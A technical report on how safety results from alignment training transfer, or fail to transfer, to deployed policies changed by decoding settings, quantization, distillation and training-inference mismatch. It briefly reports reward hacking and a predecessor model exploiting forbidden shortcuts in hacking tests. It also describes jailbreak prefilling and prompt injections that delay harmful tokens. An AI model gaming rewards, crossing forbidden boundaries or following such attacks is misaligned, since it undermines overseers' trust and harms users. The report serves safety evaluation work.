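# Which Deployed Policy Alignment Training Guarantees Cover

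## What a policy is and how deployment changes it

In alignment training, a language model's developers reward helpful and harmless replies and penalize harmful ones. Safety evaluators then send the model harmful requests and count how often it complies. Training and evaluation both act on a policy, which in this field means a system's probability distribution over replies to each input. Deployment often changes that distribution, because whoever serves the model chooses how to store its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and how to pick words from its output, usually with cost, speed and quality in mind.

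A developer might test a chat model at full numerical precision, with the model always picking the most likely next word (greedy decoding, or temperature zero). The developer might then ship a copy that stores the weights in 4 bits each and picks words partly at random, at a temperature of 0.7. Both setups are common. *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026), a benchmark of harmful requests in Bengali, queried 18 models at temperature zero. Qwen's *Quickstart*, the guide to Alibaba's Qwen3 models, recommends 0.7 for the instruct versions, and Ollama's *qwen3:30b-instruct*, a ready-made package for running one of them, uses that value by default. Ollama also lists a smaller Qwen3 model under the label Q4_K_M, a 4-bit format.

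The test covers only the full-precision, greedy system. The result may well hold for the shipped copy too, but the test doesn't show whether it does. The gap is wider for Qwen3's thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Qwen advises against greedy decoding in this mode because it can cause endless repetition, so a test at temperature zero would measure a policy that Qwen tells people not to run.

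Evaluators have a reasonable case for testing at temperature zero. *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* explains that it "isolates the model's policy decision from sampling noise", and greedy runs are easier to repeat and compare. But this report defines the policy as the distribution over replies, so the variation that users see is part of the policy, whereas the quotation suggests that it obscures a single underlying decision.

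### From a prompt to a reply

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the prompt and whatever it has written so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(s(v) / T) / Σ exp(s(u) / T)

Here s(v) is the score of token v, the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary, and T is the temperature. The system draws one token, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply ends. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024, *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*).

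The temperature T can greatly change how often a model opens with a refusal. Suppose that after a harmful request the model can choose only two first tokens, "Sorry" with a score of 2 and "Sure" with a score of 0. It opens with "Sure" 5.4% of the time at T = 0.7, 11.9% at T = 1, and 26.9% at T = 2. Greedy decoding always picks "Sorry", so a greedy test would record a perfect refusal and miss the 5.4% of responses that open with "Sure" in a system deployed at T = 0.7. A greedy test can also overstate compliance. If "Sure" had 51% of the probability, the test would record certain compliance from a system that refuses almost half the time.

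Most systems also exclude unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. These settings are not stored in the weights. Ollama's *Modelfile Reference* lists defaults of 0.8 for temperature, 40 for top-k and 0.9 for top-p, so a model packaged without its own settings runs at values its evaluators may never have tried. Even greedy decoding is less deterministic than the formula implies. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that two greedy runs of the same checkpoint (a saved set of weights) gave identical replies to only 55–63% of prompts.

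The weights alone therefore do not determine a policy. Welleck and colleagues define a generator as a function that takes the input, the model and extra parameters, such as the temperature or the number of samples, and returns a distribution over replies. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *InfAlign*, add the selection step by treating any procedure that runs on top of the model as a map from one distribution to another. They note that developers rarely use the aligned model as is. A policy thus includes at least the weights, the decoding rule that turns scores into tokens, and whatever selects among finished replies. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) points out that the serving software beneath these can also alter numerical results, even when the checkpoint stays the same.

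Developers' own documents show one set of weights running as several policies. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, run with extra parallel computation on each request. OpenAI generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as "strong proxies" for Pro's, and tests Pro separately where it judges that the setting could materially affect the risk. In the *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, OpenAI reports safety tests run at the lowest reasoning setting, to match the vast majority of usage, and capability tests run at the highest. Each choice is defensible for its purpose, but the safety and capability results are for different policies.

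In this report, the trained policy is the one whose samples the developer scored and improved during alignment training. The deployed policy is the one users interact with, after all changes to weights, decoding and selection.

### Five changes, by how much survives

Lossless speculative decoding preserves the model's whole output distribution. A small draft model proposes several tokens, the large target model checks them in one pass, and an acceptance rule keeps or replaces each proposal so that the output follows the target model's probabilities. Some systems use lossy verification, which relaxes this rule to gain speed and produces a different policy.

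Changing the temperature rescales the same token scores. At any given step, the tokens keep their order of likelihood, but the unlikely ones appear more or less often.

With best-of-n selection, the system samples n replies from the underlying policy, a scoring model ranks them, and the user receives the top one. The policy could have produced that reply without selection, but the scoring model also affects how likely the user is to receive it.

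Quantization stores the weights, or other numbers used at inference, with fewer bits. This slightly changes the weights and therefore the token scores, so the most likely token can change. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) reports quantized copies that kept their general quality but refused far less often. Two copies with the same bit width, such as 4-bit, can also differ. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) lists the quantization method, calibration data, excluded layers and hardware among the possible causes. Each build, meaning one particular quantized copy made by one method with one setting, is therefore worth testing separately.

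Distillation changes the policy most, because it trains a student model on a teacher's replies or token probabilities. The student has its own weights, and its safety behavior comes from what the training examples conveyed and what it had before. Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) found in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* that models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 were consistently less safe than the base models they started from.

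This order shows how much one can infer about the deployed policy before testing it, from everything in the lossless case to very little after distillation. It does not rank the changes by danger. An extreme temperature leaves every weight unchanged but can do more damage than careful quantization. *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* cites a 2024 result by Huang and colleagues in which decoding settings alone could shift the safety rates of open models from near zero to over 95% on the same prompts.

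### Refusals, attacks and the judge

Safety results are usually reported as rates. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the model declines. The attack success rate is the share of harmful or adversarial requests that get a harmful reply. Li and colleagues compute it as the number of unsafe responses divided by the number of unsafe prompts. The two rates need not add up to 100%, because some replies, such as garbled text, are neither refusals nor helpful to the person asking. An evaluator who looks only at attack success will score garbled text as safe.

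Over-refusal, which means declining a harmless request, needs to be measured separately, because a system that refused everything would have a perfect refusal rate but be useless. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026), an evaluation platform that has covered more than 120 models, reports a model that scores 99.3 on safety alignment while refusing one in three benign queries. A deployment change can affect attack success and over-refusal at the same time, so a fall in attack success alone may only mean that the system refuses more requests of every kind.

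Each of these numbers depends on a judge, the model or person that labels a reply as harmful or not, so a comparison of two policies means little unless the same judge labels both. Studies also define harm differently. Li and colleagues count a response as unsafe if either the visible answer or the reasoning before it contains harmful content. They run the judge nine times and take the majority label to make the labels more stable. *When Choices Become Risks* (2026) counts both harmful assistance and replies that substantively prefer or justify a harmful option in a multiple-choice question, and it warns that results are sensitive to the judge model and the wording of its instructions. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, a 7-billion-parameter model answered a set of hazardous prompts at temperature 1. The study's main judge labeled 6.0% of the answers unsafe,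 and a second judge labeled 2.0% unsafe.

### How far apart two policies lie

Comparing policies by their rates requires a judge, but two mathematical measures can be used to compare the policies' distributions directly. Suppose the tested policy refuses one prompt with probability 0.95 and complies with probability 0.05, while the deployed policy refuses it with probability 0.85 and complies with probability 0.15.

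Total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that the two policies give to any one event. Here it is 0.10, since both outcomes shift by ten percentage points. It also equals one minus the overlap, which is the sum of the smaller probability for each outcome (0.85 + 0.05 = 0.90). Speculative decoding uses the same quantity. *On the SPOT* (2026), which applies the technique to diffusion language models, proves that the chance of accepting a draft proposal equals one minus the total variation distance between draft and target.

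KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) ln( P(y) / Q(y) )

KL divergence is measured in nats when computed with the natural logarithm, and its value depends on the order of the two policies. With the deployed policy as P and the tested one as Q, the example gives 0.85 × ln(0.85/0.95) + 0.15 × ln(0.15/0.05), or about 0.070 nats. Swapping the two gives about 0.051 nats. KL divergence appears throughout alignment because a common form of training maximizes reward minus a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from a reference model.

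For deployment decisions, total variation is easier to interpret than KL divergence. If the total variation distance between two policies on a prompt is 0.10, the probability of any category of reply, such as harmful replies, differs by at most ten percentage points. The true change in the refusal rate may be far smaller. For example, a deployed model that refuses as often as the tested one but words all its refusals differently can be far from it in total variation. KL divergence also gives an upper bound, through Pinsker's inequality, which states that total variation is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. For the 0.070 nats above, this bound is 0.19, nearly twice the true distance.

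Greedy testing can make KL divergence infinite even when the tested and deployed policies differ only slightly. In the "Sorry" and "Sure" example, the tested greedy policy gives "Sure" a probability of zero, and the deployed policy at T = 0.7 gives it 5.4%. The total variation is 0.054, but the KL divergence of the deployed policy from the tested one is infinite because the deployed policy sometimes outputs "Sure" and the tested one never does.

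### Three senses of "guarantee"

People use the word "guarantee" for claims of very different strength, the strongest being a proof. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2022) and *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (2023) each prove that their acceptance rule reproduces the target distribution exactly with any draft model. Such a proof shows that two policies are the same, but not that either is safe. Proofs about risk also exist, but each holds only for the policy it was computed for. *BEAVER* (2025), a verification method, computes deterministic bounds on a model's risk for a given prompt. Its main experiments verify the distribution at temperature 1. When its developers instead verified the greedy policy of one small model, the number of prompts classed as risky for toxicity fell from 52 to 31 out of 300.

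A statistical bound is weaker because it comes from a sample. If an evaluator draws 300 requests at random and sees no harmful reply, the failure rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence, since a system that failed 1% of the time would pass all 300 only about 5% of the time. Extending this bound to later use is valid only if later requests come from the same source and later replies come from the same policy.

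Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, measured what happens when the second assumption fails. Conformal prediction uses a threshold set on a calibration sample to return a set of candidate answers, with a guarantee that the set contains the correct one at a chosen rate, here 90%. The researchers fixed deployment at 4-bit precision and temperature 0.5 and ran eight small models on a multiple-choice benchmark. When calibration used the same settings, the sets contained the correct answer 90.2% of the time. When calibration used other combinations of precision and temperature, the average dropped to 63.9% and the worst case to 50.8%, with the same models and the same distribution of questions. The task was question answering rather than refusal, so the sizes of these drops do not carry over to safety rates, but a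 confidence interval on a refusal rate relies on the same assumption.

The third sense is an observed tendency, meaning that the model behaved well in the situations somebody tried. Most of what alignment training offers is of this kind. Training raises the average score of sampled replies on prompts the developer chose, but no theorem turns that average into a limit on harmful replies to other prompts. The softmax formula also rules out certainty, because at any temperature above zero every token keeps a nonzero probability unless a cutoff such as top-k removes it. Test results do not fully establish how the model will behave in deployment, because evaluators seldom draw their prompts at random from real use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 95% confidence intervals for refusals on a fixed set of adversarial prompts, and it cautions that error rates on its deliberately difficult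 safety tests do not represent average traffic.

That card describes a test that planted forbidden shortcuts inside very hard hacking exercises. GPT-6 Astra never attacked them, whereas its predecessor did so in 55.4% of cases, but OpenAI writes that a rate of zero does not establish that the model would respect every boundary in real use. Two years earlier, OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) said that exact performance in production might vary slightly with the final parameters and the system prompt, the standing instructions that a deployer places before the user's text.

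The meaning of "guarantee" matters most once the policy changes. An engineer can check whether the new system still meets the stated assumptions of a proof or a statistical bound. A tendency has no stated assumptions, so evidence that it still holds has to come from the deployed policy itself or from a reason to think that policy is close to the trained one.

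## Identify the policy that training optimized

The training objective gives most of the information needed to identify the trained policy. In its usual form, the developer adjusts the model's policy π to maximize

E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL( π ‖ π_ref )

Here x is a training prompt, y is a reply sampled from π, and r(x, y) is the score from a reward model that developers train to predict which replies people prefer. The reference model π_ref is usually the same model at an earlier stage, after it learned to imitate good example replies. The coefficient β sets how strongly training penalizes π for moving away from π_ref. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* that developers add this penalty because maximizing the reward alone degrades the replies.

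### The ideal solution keeps every reply

The objective has an exact solution, which Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, describe as well known:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities in π* add up to one. For a single prompt, the objective equals β ln Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). Only the second term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions match, so the objective is largest when π = π*.

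The exponential of a finite reward is never zero. Every reply that the reference model can produce, including the harmful replies that this kind of training makes rarer, therefore keeps a probability above zero.

How rare they become depends on β. Suppose the reference model complies with a harmful request 20% of the time, and the reward model scores a refusal 1 and compliance 0. The odds of compliance start at 0.25, and the ideal solution multiplies them by exp(−1/β). With β = 0.5, the model still complies 3.3% of the time. With β = 0.1, the value in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on an open model family, it complies about once in 88,000 requests. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on DeepSeek's reasoning model, gives a coefficient of 0.001, which would leave a probability with more than 400 zeros after the decimal point. (β has meaning only relative to the scale of the reward, so these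 figures illustrate the formula and do not describe those models.)

At such values the leftover probability would hardly matter if training reached the ideal solution and the reward model scored every harmful reply correctly, but neither is safe to assume. DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its second training stage, because it found that more steps with these rewards may lead to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without improving its replies. And if the reward model scores some kind of harmful reply as highly as a refusal, the formula keeps the odds between the two the same as in the reference model.

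The reference model can also change during training. DeepSeek replaced it with the latest policy every 400 steps in the first stage. If training reached the ideal solution before each replacement, k rounds would have the same effect as dividing β by k. The published coefficient therefore understates how far the final policy may drift from the original reference. Other developers drop the penalty. *Internalize the Temperature* (2026) lists the penalty as disabled in its runs of DAPO, an open recipe for training reasoning. Without the penalty, the formula above no longer applies, and only the softmax keeps the probabilities of low-scoring replies above zero.

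### What the objective averages over

The expected reward is an average over training prompts, computed with one reward model and one method of sampling replies. That average can omit safety for some prompts. DeepSeek trained its safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with replies labeled safe or unsafe. During the later reinforcement learning, each general prompt belonged to either a safety set or a helpfulness set and received only that set's reward, so the safety model did not score replies to prompts in the helpfulness set.

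The sampling settings determine which distribution produces the rollouts. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) derives that when rollouts are sampled at temperature T, the objective averages over the temperature-scaled distribution, which equals the model's own distribution only at T = 1. The settings also affect the trained weights. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) varied only the rollout sampler and found that a fixed temperature moved the resulting policy along a trade-off between accuracy and coverage (the chance that repeated sampling produces a correct answer), without improving both.

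*Look Inward to Explore Outward* (2026) calls a rollout temperature of 1.0 the default in most research on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains models on tasks whose answers a program can check. Evaluation and serving often use a different temperature. *Router Drift Control* (2026), *Start Classifying* (2026) and *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) each list separate settings for training and evaluation. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) gives DeepSeek's reported serving settings, including the temperature in its web interface.

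| Source | Rollouts in training | Evaluation or serving |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1*, first stage | T = 1.0 | T = 0.6, top-p 0.95 (serving) |
| *DeepSeek-R1*, second stage | T = 0.7 | T = 0.6, top-p 0.95 (serving) |
| *Router Drift Control* | T = 1.0, top-p 1.0, no top-k | T = 0.6, top-p 0.95, top-k 20 |
| *Start Classifying*, search task | T = 1.0, top-p 1.0 | greedy |
| *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* | T = 1.0, top-p 0.95 | T = 1.0, top-p 0.7 |

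The last row shows why temperature alone does not identify a policy. Both columns have T = 1.0, but the researchers narrowed top-p for evaluation to reduce variance.

Most of these runs trained reasoning, so the gaps in the table do not translate directly into gaps in safety training. For DeepSeek-R1, the relevant gap is smaller than the one in the first row, because preference-based rewards entered only in the second stage, when the rollout temperature was 0.7, and DeepSeek serves the model at 0.6. DeepSeek lowered the rollout temperature because higher values in that stage produced incoherent text.

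Serving settings are harder to find for closed models. According to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all set a default temperature of 1.0 in their APIs but do not disclose the settings of their own chat products. A recommended setting may also differ from the one in use. *React-ing to Grace Hopper 200* (2026) describes a coding tool that sent temperature zero to Kimi-K2.5 by default, although the model's developer specifies 1.0. Generation stalled for minutes until the researchers overrode the default.

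### One set of weights, two engines

Even at a known temperature, a training run usually involves two slightly different policies, because developers split the work between two pieces of software. One cycle runs as follows:

1. An inference engine, such as vLLM or SGLang, loads the current weights and samples replies quickly.
2. A reward model or an automatic checker scores the replies.
3. A training engine, such as FSDP or Megatron, loads the same weights, computes the probability of each sampled token, and changes the weights to make high-scoring replies likelier.
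4. The inference engine receives the new weights, and the cycle repeats.

The third step assumes that the training engine assigns each token the same probability the inference engine did when sampling it. In practice, the engines use different low-level code, add numbers in different orders and may round them differently. Rounded sums depend on the order of addition, so the engines compute slightly different token scores, which the softmax turns into different probabilities. Researchers call this training-inference mismatch. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) traces it through one greedy reply from Qwen3-8B. The inference engine wrote "The problem states that", but the training engine, with the same weights, ranked a colon and a line break above "that".

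The mismatch is much larger in mixture-of-experts models, which contain many subnetworks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Because the router makes a discrete choice, a tiny numerical difference can send a token to different experts. *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao et al., 2026) compared a mixture-of-experts model with a dense one, which uses all its weights for every token. At each of 6,000 positions in generated text, it compared the two engines' log-probabilities for the most likely tokens. The engines differed by more than 0.5, a factor of about 1.65 in probability, for 0.003% of entries in the dense model and 9.87% in the mixture-of-experts model. The largest difference was 1.00 in the dense model and 10.47 in the mixture-of-experts model.

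Many of those entries are tokens that the model would rarely choose, so the full distributions are closer than the percentages suggest. The pattern also holds for sampled tokens, where the log-odds differed by more than 1 for 0.028% of tokens in the dense model and 1.13% in the mixture-of-experts model. The two engines picked the same experts at all 24 layers for only 8.0% of positions. Even at those positions, 4.51% of entries differed by more than 0.5, so different expert choices at the current token cannot explain the whole gap.

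Small differences of this kind can ruin a training run. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* introduces an inference engine that matches the training engine bit for bit and compares it with vLLM. On a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, the vLLM run began to degrade after step 280, and its score on held-out mathematics problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The matched run reached 0.534. In the first ten steps of another run with mismatched engines, the updates did not move the probabilities of 17.3% of tokens in the intended direction. The paper's explanation is that the updates improve the policy as the training engine computes it, but some of that improvement is lost when the inference engine runs the updated weights.

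Asynchronous training adds a second source of mismatch because the inference engine keeps sampling with old weights while the training engine updates them. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, found that the numerical mismatch stays roughly constant while the mismatch from old weights grows, and that a remedy for one can fail on the other. A correction called score centering reached 46.5% test accuracy with an 8-bit inference engine, the same as training without the mismatch, but 12.2% with old weights.

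Developers have several other remedies. Importance weighting multiplies each token's contribution to the update by the ratio of the training engine's probability to the inference engine's. These ratios are occasionally enormous, so developers cap them, which makes updates more stable but introduces some bias. Higher numerical precision reduces the rounding differences. Routing replay records which experts the inference engine chose and makes the training engine use the same ones. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025), which introduced one form of routing replay, identifies routing differences as the primary source of instability in mixture-of-experts training.

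Yu and colleagues compared corrections on three mixture-of-experts models. On the smallest, average accuracy across five mathematics benchmarks was 31.0% without correction, 31.4% with a fixed cap, and 31.0% with 16-bit floating-point numbers that round more finely. Their own method, which sets a tighter cap for tokens to which the training engine assigns higher probability, reached 34.8%. On the largest model, the gain from their method was only 1.6 points.

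Of these remedies, only matching the two engines' code and precision makes their policies agree outside the training loop, where the deployed model runs. Importance weighting corrects the update but leaves the engines' distributions as far apart as before. Routing replay aligns the engines during training, but a deployed model chooses its experts without the replayed routes.

The trained policy is therefore two policies, the inference engine's, which produced the scored replies, and the training engine's, which the updates improved. Deployment also runs on an inference engine, so the better baseline for comparison is the inference engine's policy with the final weights and the rollout settings. These studies show that the mismatch between the two engines can affect what a model learns. None of them measured refusals, and their results don't establish how much the mismatch changes safety behavior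 after successful training.

### Training methods that prove something

A few training methods come with a proof about harmful replies. Chittepu and colleagues train a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harmfulness, and split the prompts into two sets. On the first set, they train a candidate policy to be as helpful as possible while keeping a deliberately pessimistic estimate of its average cost below a threshold τ. They then run the candidate on the second set, which held 4,000 prompts in their experiments, score its replies with the cost model, and compute an upper confidence bound on the average cost. The method returns the candidate if the bound is at or below τ, and "No Solution Found" otherwise.

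The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the method does not return a policy for which

E[ C(x, y) ] > τ

Here x comes from the training distribution of prompts, y comes from the returned policy, and C is the learned cost model. The researchers set δ to 0.1, so the whole procedure should return a policy that breaks the constraint at most 10% of the time. This does not mean that at most 10% of replies are harmful. The proof also assumes that the average of the test scores follows a normal distribution, which is reasonable for large samples. If the costs have known bounds, Hoeffding's inequality can replace this assumption.

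The constraint applies to average cost, so a policy can satisfy it and still produce harmful replies. If 95% of replies cost −2 and 5% cost +10, the average is −1.4, below a threshold of zero. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) notes that many methods similarly replace a limit on the cost of outputs with a limit on expected cost.

Another weakness is that a cost score of zero may not separate harmless replies from harmful ones. Chittepu and colleagues fit their cost model only to comparisons between two replies to the same prompt. They left out the terms that an earlier method, Safe RLHF, uses to push costs up for harmful replies and down for harmless ones. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score would fit them equally well. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) also report in *Certifiable Safe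 RLHF* that learned cost models often respond more to surface keywords than to intent, and can score replies as unsafe that people had labeled safe.

In 30 trials with a small model, the method never returned a policy that broke the constraint. This result agrees with the theorem but by itself is a weak test of it, because the true failure rate could still be as high as about 9.5% at 95% confidence.

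The proof no longer applies after many ordinary deployment changes, even if they make the model safer. A new temperature, a top-p cutoff or best-of-n selection changes the distribution of y. Quantization, distillation or further training replaces the policy. A new system prompt or any shift in what users ask changes x, and the researchers warn that adversarial rephrasing can degrade the guarantee. The proof still applies under lossless speculative decoding.

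However, the guarantee comes from the held-out test, not from the training before it. A deployer who has the cost model and fresh prompts from the same source could get a new guarantee by running the test on the deployed policy. Testing one build after another until one passes would weaken the guarantee, since each attempt is another chance for an unsafe build to pass by luck.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that, with high probability, every policy their method runs during training satisfies the harmlessness constraints. The method adds the logarithm of each constraint's safety margin to the objective. As a margin shrinks toward zero, this term pushes the policy away from the boundary, and the step size is small enough that no update crosses it. The proof requires a starting policy that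 already meets every constraint by some margin, and a known form for how human judgments depend on the quality of replies.

These constraints are also averages, and the guarantee covers only the policies that the method ran. Scale is another obstacle, because the bound on the number of human judgments includes a term that grows with the fifth power of the number of trained parameters. For a million parameters, that factor alone is 10^30.

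### Facts to collect

To identify the trained policy, a deployer should ask the developer for the following:

- The exact checkpoint, including the training stage and step. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports a safety score of 68.8 for its 32-billion-parameter thinking model after 750 steps of reinforcement learning, and 83.6 for the version that continued to 2,300 steps.
- The rollout temperature, top-p and top-k in the stage that used safety rewards, which may differ from those in earlier stages.
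- The names and versions of the inference and training engines, how often they synchronized weights, and which mismatch corrections the developer applied.
- The numerical precision of each engine, since the two may differ.
- The prompt template, meaning the system prompt and the format around the user's text. DeepSeek reports that R1 is sensitive to prompts and that adding worked examples consistently lowers its performance.

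## Test whether a safety result carries over to another policy

Suppose an evaluator has measured a harm rate on one policy and wants to apply it to another. The evaluator can use the distance between the two policies to prove a limit on how much the rate can differ, or run both policies on the same prompts and compare the harm labels. Most deployers will have to run the comparison, because a proof requires the token probabilities of both models and the limit is often too loose to be useful.

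### Limits from the distance between policies

Two policies' probabilities of giving a harmful reply to a prompt differ by at most d, the total variation distance between the policies on that prompt. A benchmark's harm rate is an average over its prompts, so it differs by at most the average of d. Computing d exactly requires comparing the policies' probabilities for every possible reply. KL divergence is easier to estimate, by sampling replies from one policy and averaging the logarithm of the probability ratio. Pinsker's inequality then gives d ≤ √(KL / 2).

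A KL divergence of 0.02 nats gives d ≤ 0.10, so Pinsker's inequality guarantees only that a harm rate of 1% rises to no more than 11%. A tighter limit is available when harm is rare. Sorting replies into harmful and harmless cannot increase the KL divergence, so the divergence between the two harm rates is also at most 0.02 nats. With the deployed policy as P and a tested rate of 1%, this limits the deployed rate to about 3.6%, which is still more than triple the tested rate.

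These limits hold only for the prompts on which the evaluator measured the divergence. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) constructs two policies that match except in one context, where their KL divergence is 1 nat. As that context becomes rarer, the average divergence falls toward zero, but the policies still differ just as much there. A low average on ordinary chat is therefore weak evidence that two policies behave alike on jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a model's refusals.

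Engineers often measure the difference between two models one token at a time. These differences build up over a reply because, as *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, a difference at one token changes the context for every later token. If the total variation distance is at most 0.001 at each token, whatever the preceding text, adding these distances over 500 tokens gives a limit of 50 percentage points on the change in harm rate. A slightly tighter limit comes from the chance that the two policies write the same reply, which is at least 0.999^500, or 61%. This lowers the limit to 39 points, which is still too loose for most decisions.

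Li and colleagues also derive a limit from KL divergence. The per-token divergences add up to the divergence of the whole reply, and Pinsker's inequality gives a limit equal to the square root of half that total. The limit therefore grows with the square root of the reply's length rather than with the length.

Which route gives the lower limit depends on which tokens change. Suppose the deployed policy raises one of two equally likely tokens from 50% to 50.1% at every step. The total variation distance is 0.001 per token, so over 500 tokens simple addition gives a limit of 50 points, while the KL route gives a limit of 2.2 points. If the policy instead raises a rare token from 0.01% to 0.11% at every step, simple addition still gives 50 points, but the KL route gives 64. The rare-token case matters for safety because a harmful reply may begin with a token that the tested policy almost never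 chose.

### Why the first tokens matter most

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, prove a sharper limit, which weights each token's difference by how much that token can change the outcome:

| H(deployed) − H(tested) | ≤ Σ E[ d(t) × I(t) ]

H is the harm rate, and the sum runs over token positions t. The distance d(t) is the total variation distance between the two policies' next-token probabilities after the same text. The sensitivity I(t) is the difference between the highest and lowest probability of a harmful reply across the possible choices of token t, if the tested policy writes the rest. E averages over the text the deployed policy has written before token t.

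The proof replaces the tested policy with the deployed policy one token at a time. It starts with a reply written entirely by the tested policy. Next, the deployed policy writes the first token and the tested policy writes the rest, then the deployed policy writes the first two tokens, and so on. Each step changes which policy writes a single token, so the harm rate can change by at most the average of d(t) × I(t) for that token. Adding these maximum changes gives the limit.

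Weighting each token's distance by how much that token can affect the outcome can greatly lower the limit. Take the 500-token reply again, with a distance of 0.001 at every token. Suppose each of the first five tokens can change the probability of harm by up to 100 percentage points, and each later token by at most one. The limit falls from 50 points to about 1. But if the policies differ by 0.05 at each of the first five tokens, those tokens alone contribute 25 points to the limit.

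The assumption that early tokens matter most has good experimental support. Zhang and colleagues estimated the sensitivity at different token positions and found it concentrated at the start of replies to jailbreaks and prompt injections (malicious instructions that conflict with the intended task). Sensitivity was spread more evenly for mathematics and coding, where a mistake at any step can spoil the answer.

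Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, shows the effect more directly. He sent 562 harmful requests to small chat models and sometimes wrote the first few tokens of a compliant reply. At full precision, Llama-3.2-3B produced harmful content for 6.4% of requests when it began the reply itself. The rate was 29.0% when Kaya supplied the first two tokens and 30.6% when he supplied the first eight, so the first two accounted for nearly all of the increase.

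In practice, the weighted limit is an approximation, because computing the sensitivity exactly would require trying every token in the vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues tried only the most likely ones and sampled several continuations of each, so the limit could miss an unlikely token that leads to harm. Attackers can also delay the decisive tokens, as in the prompt injections Zhang and colleagues tested, which made the model repeat the original question before the malicious behavior began.

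### Run both policies on the same prompts

In a paired comparison, both policies receive the same prompts, system prompt and length cap, and the same judge labels all the replies. Each prompt then falls into one of four groups. The table shows Kaya's comparison of Qwen2.5-3B with a 4-bit copy, in which he supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply.

| | Copy harmful | Copy not harmful |
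|---|---|---|
| Original harmful | 68 | 33 |
| Original not harmful | 68 | 393 |

The harm rate rose from 18.0% to 24.2%, a shift of 6.2 percentage points. The label changed for 101 of the 562 prompts, a churn of 18.0%. In the same test, a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B had a churn of 18.5% but no shift, because 52 labels changed in each direction. An evaluator needs to report both the shift and the churn, since neither can be determined from the other.

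Such cancellation is common. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) analyzed 1,707 published comparisons of accuracy, not safety, between a compressed model and its baseline. The median churn was about five times the median shift. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those they answered different questions correctly.

Churn is hard to interpret without a control, meaning a change that should not matter. For sampled replies, the simplest control is a second run of the same policy. When Kaya ran the same full-precision weights twice at a temperature of 0.7, the labels disagreed on 15.1% of prompts for Qwen2.5-3B and 18.9% for Llama-3.2-3B. Labels for the original and the 4-bit copy disagreed on 18.1% and 19.4% of prompts, respectively, so most of the churn would have appeared without quantization. For greedy decoding, where a second run of the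 same weights changed nothing, he used 8-bit copies as the control.

If the deployed policy comes from further training, the control should include training runs with different random seeds. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned a small Llama model five times on the same data with the same settings. In the most extreme case, the model fulfilled between 73% and 82% of 440 unsafe requests, depending on the seed. A nine-point gap between two such models would therefore be weak evidence that one training method is safer than another.

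McNemar's test uses only the prompts whose labels changed to check whether a shift is larger than chance would explain. If both policies have the same harm rate, a label that changes is equally likely to change in either direction. A split of 68 to 33 is very unlikely under that assumption, and Kaya reports a p-value of 0.0019 after correcting for multiple tests. The even split for Llama-3.2-3B gives no evidence of a shift.

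Pooling results can hide a real shift. When Kaya pooled the labels from all three of his models, they split 138 to 112, and the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.11). The same could happen if an evaluator pooled several kinds of harmful request and only one had become more dangerous.

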